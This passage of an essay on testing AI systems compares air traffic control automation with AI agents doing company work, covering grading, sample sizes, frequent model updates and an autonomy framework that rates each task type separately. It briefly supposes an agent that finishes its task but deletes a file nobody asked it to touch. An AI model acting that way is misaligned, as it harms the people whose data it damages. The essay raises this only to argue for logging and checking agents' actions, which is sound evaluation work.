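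*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, suggests questions that come closer to a test. Does the evidence cover abnormal and borderline conditions? Is the person's expected role realistic in those conditions? How will anyone notice if performance gets worse after the system goes into use?

The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation in September 2026.

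### Air traffic control and AI agents as places to test

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. They are harder to test than air traffic automation in some ways and easier in others:

| | Air traffic control | Work by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Two aircraft too close together, in miles and feet | Often a matter of judgement |
| Past cases | Radar recordings and flight plans | Files and logs, often without an agreed right answer |
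| Possible actions | Mostly changes of route, heading, level and speed | Anything the agent's tools allow |
| People to compare with | Controllers licensed for the sector | People with very different skills |
| Frequency of errors | Too low to measure in a short trial | Often high enough to measure in a few hundred tasks |
| Repeating a case | Only in a simulator | Often possible in a copy of the files |
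| Changes to the machine | Issue 02 covers only models frozen at approval | New versions every few months |

The basic design also works well for companies. A company can give the same tasks to its staff and to an agent, compare its rule with simple ones, and hold back whole clients or types of work for testing. Running an agent on a copy of the files is better than silent running in a control centre, because the agent's actions change the files. But a copied mailbox can't show how a customer would have answered a different email. Random assignment is also easier when someone reviews the work before it leaves the company.

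Counting errors transfers less well. Software can detect a loss of separation automatically, while two experts may disagree about whether a report is good enough to send. The company should have two people grade at least some of the results without knowing who did the work. If the graders disagree on 5% of cases, the test can't show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, however many cases it includes. An agent can also complete its task but do damage elsewhere, for example by deleting a file that nobody asked it to touch, so the graders need a record of its actions as well as the finished work.

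The choice of people to test also matters more. A licence shows that a controller can handle the sector, but contractors and regular maintainers can differ greatly in speed, as METR's timings showed. The company therefore has to test the people who would do the work.

The greatest difficulty is how quickly AI systems change. If a new version arrives after three months, the company has to get through more than 330 tasks a day to complete a test of 30,000, and then start again. At five minutes of checking per task, each round would take 2,500 hours. The company can reuse its staff's results on a fixed set of tasks, so it only has to run the new version on them. But developers may train later versions on those tasks if they become public, so the company has to keep some of the set private and keep adding new cases.

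One way to manage these changes is to let a system earn more autonomy on each type of task separately. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, rates a task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be and how well the system has done on that type of task. These ratings determine which of four levels of autonomy the system gets. A system with no record on a task type starts as unproven, whatever its general abilities, and can improve this rating only through evidence from lower levels of autonomy. For a well-defined, easily checked task on which the system has a mature record, the framework allows level 4 if errors would do little harm, but only level 2 if they could be serious.

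This is a sensible safeguard against assuming that a system will do well on complex work because it did well on simple work. It also brings back the missing-outcome problem, because an unproven system isn't allowed to freely take on tasks with serious consequences and so can't build a record on them through normal use. The evidence has to come from simulations, silent running or harmless versions of the same task. The ratings also need quantitative support. A system with no errors in 300 results may look mature, but its true error rate could still be 1 in 100.
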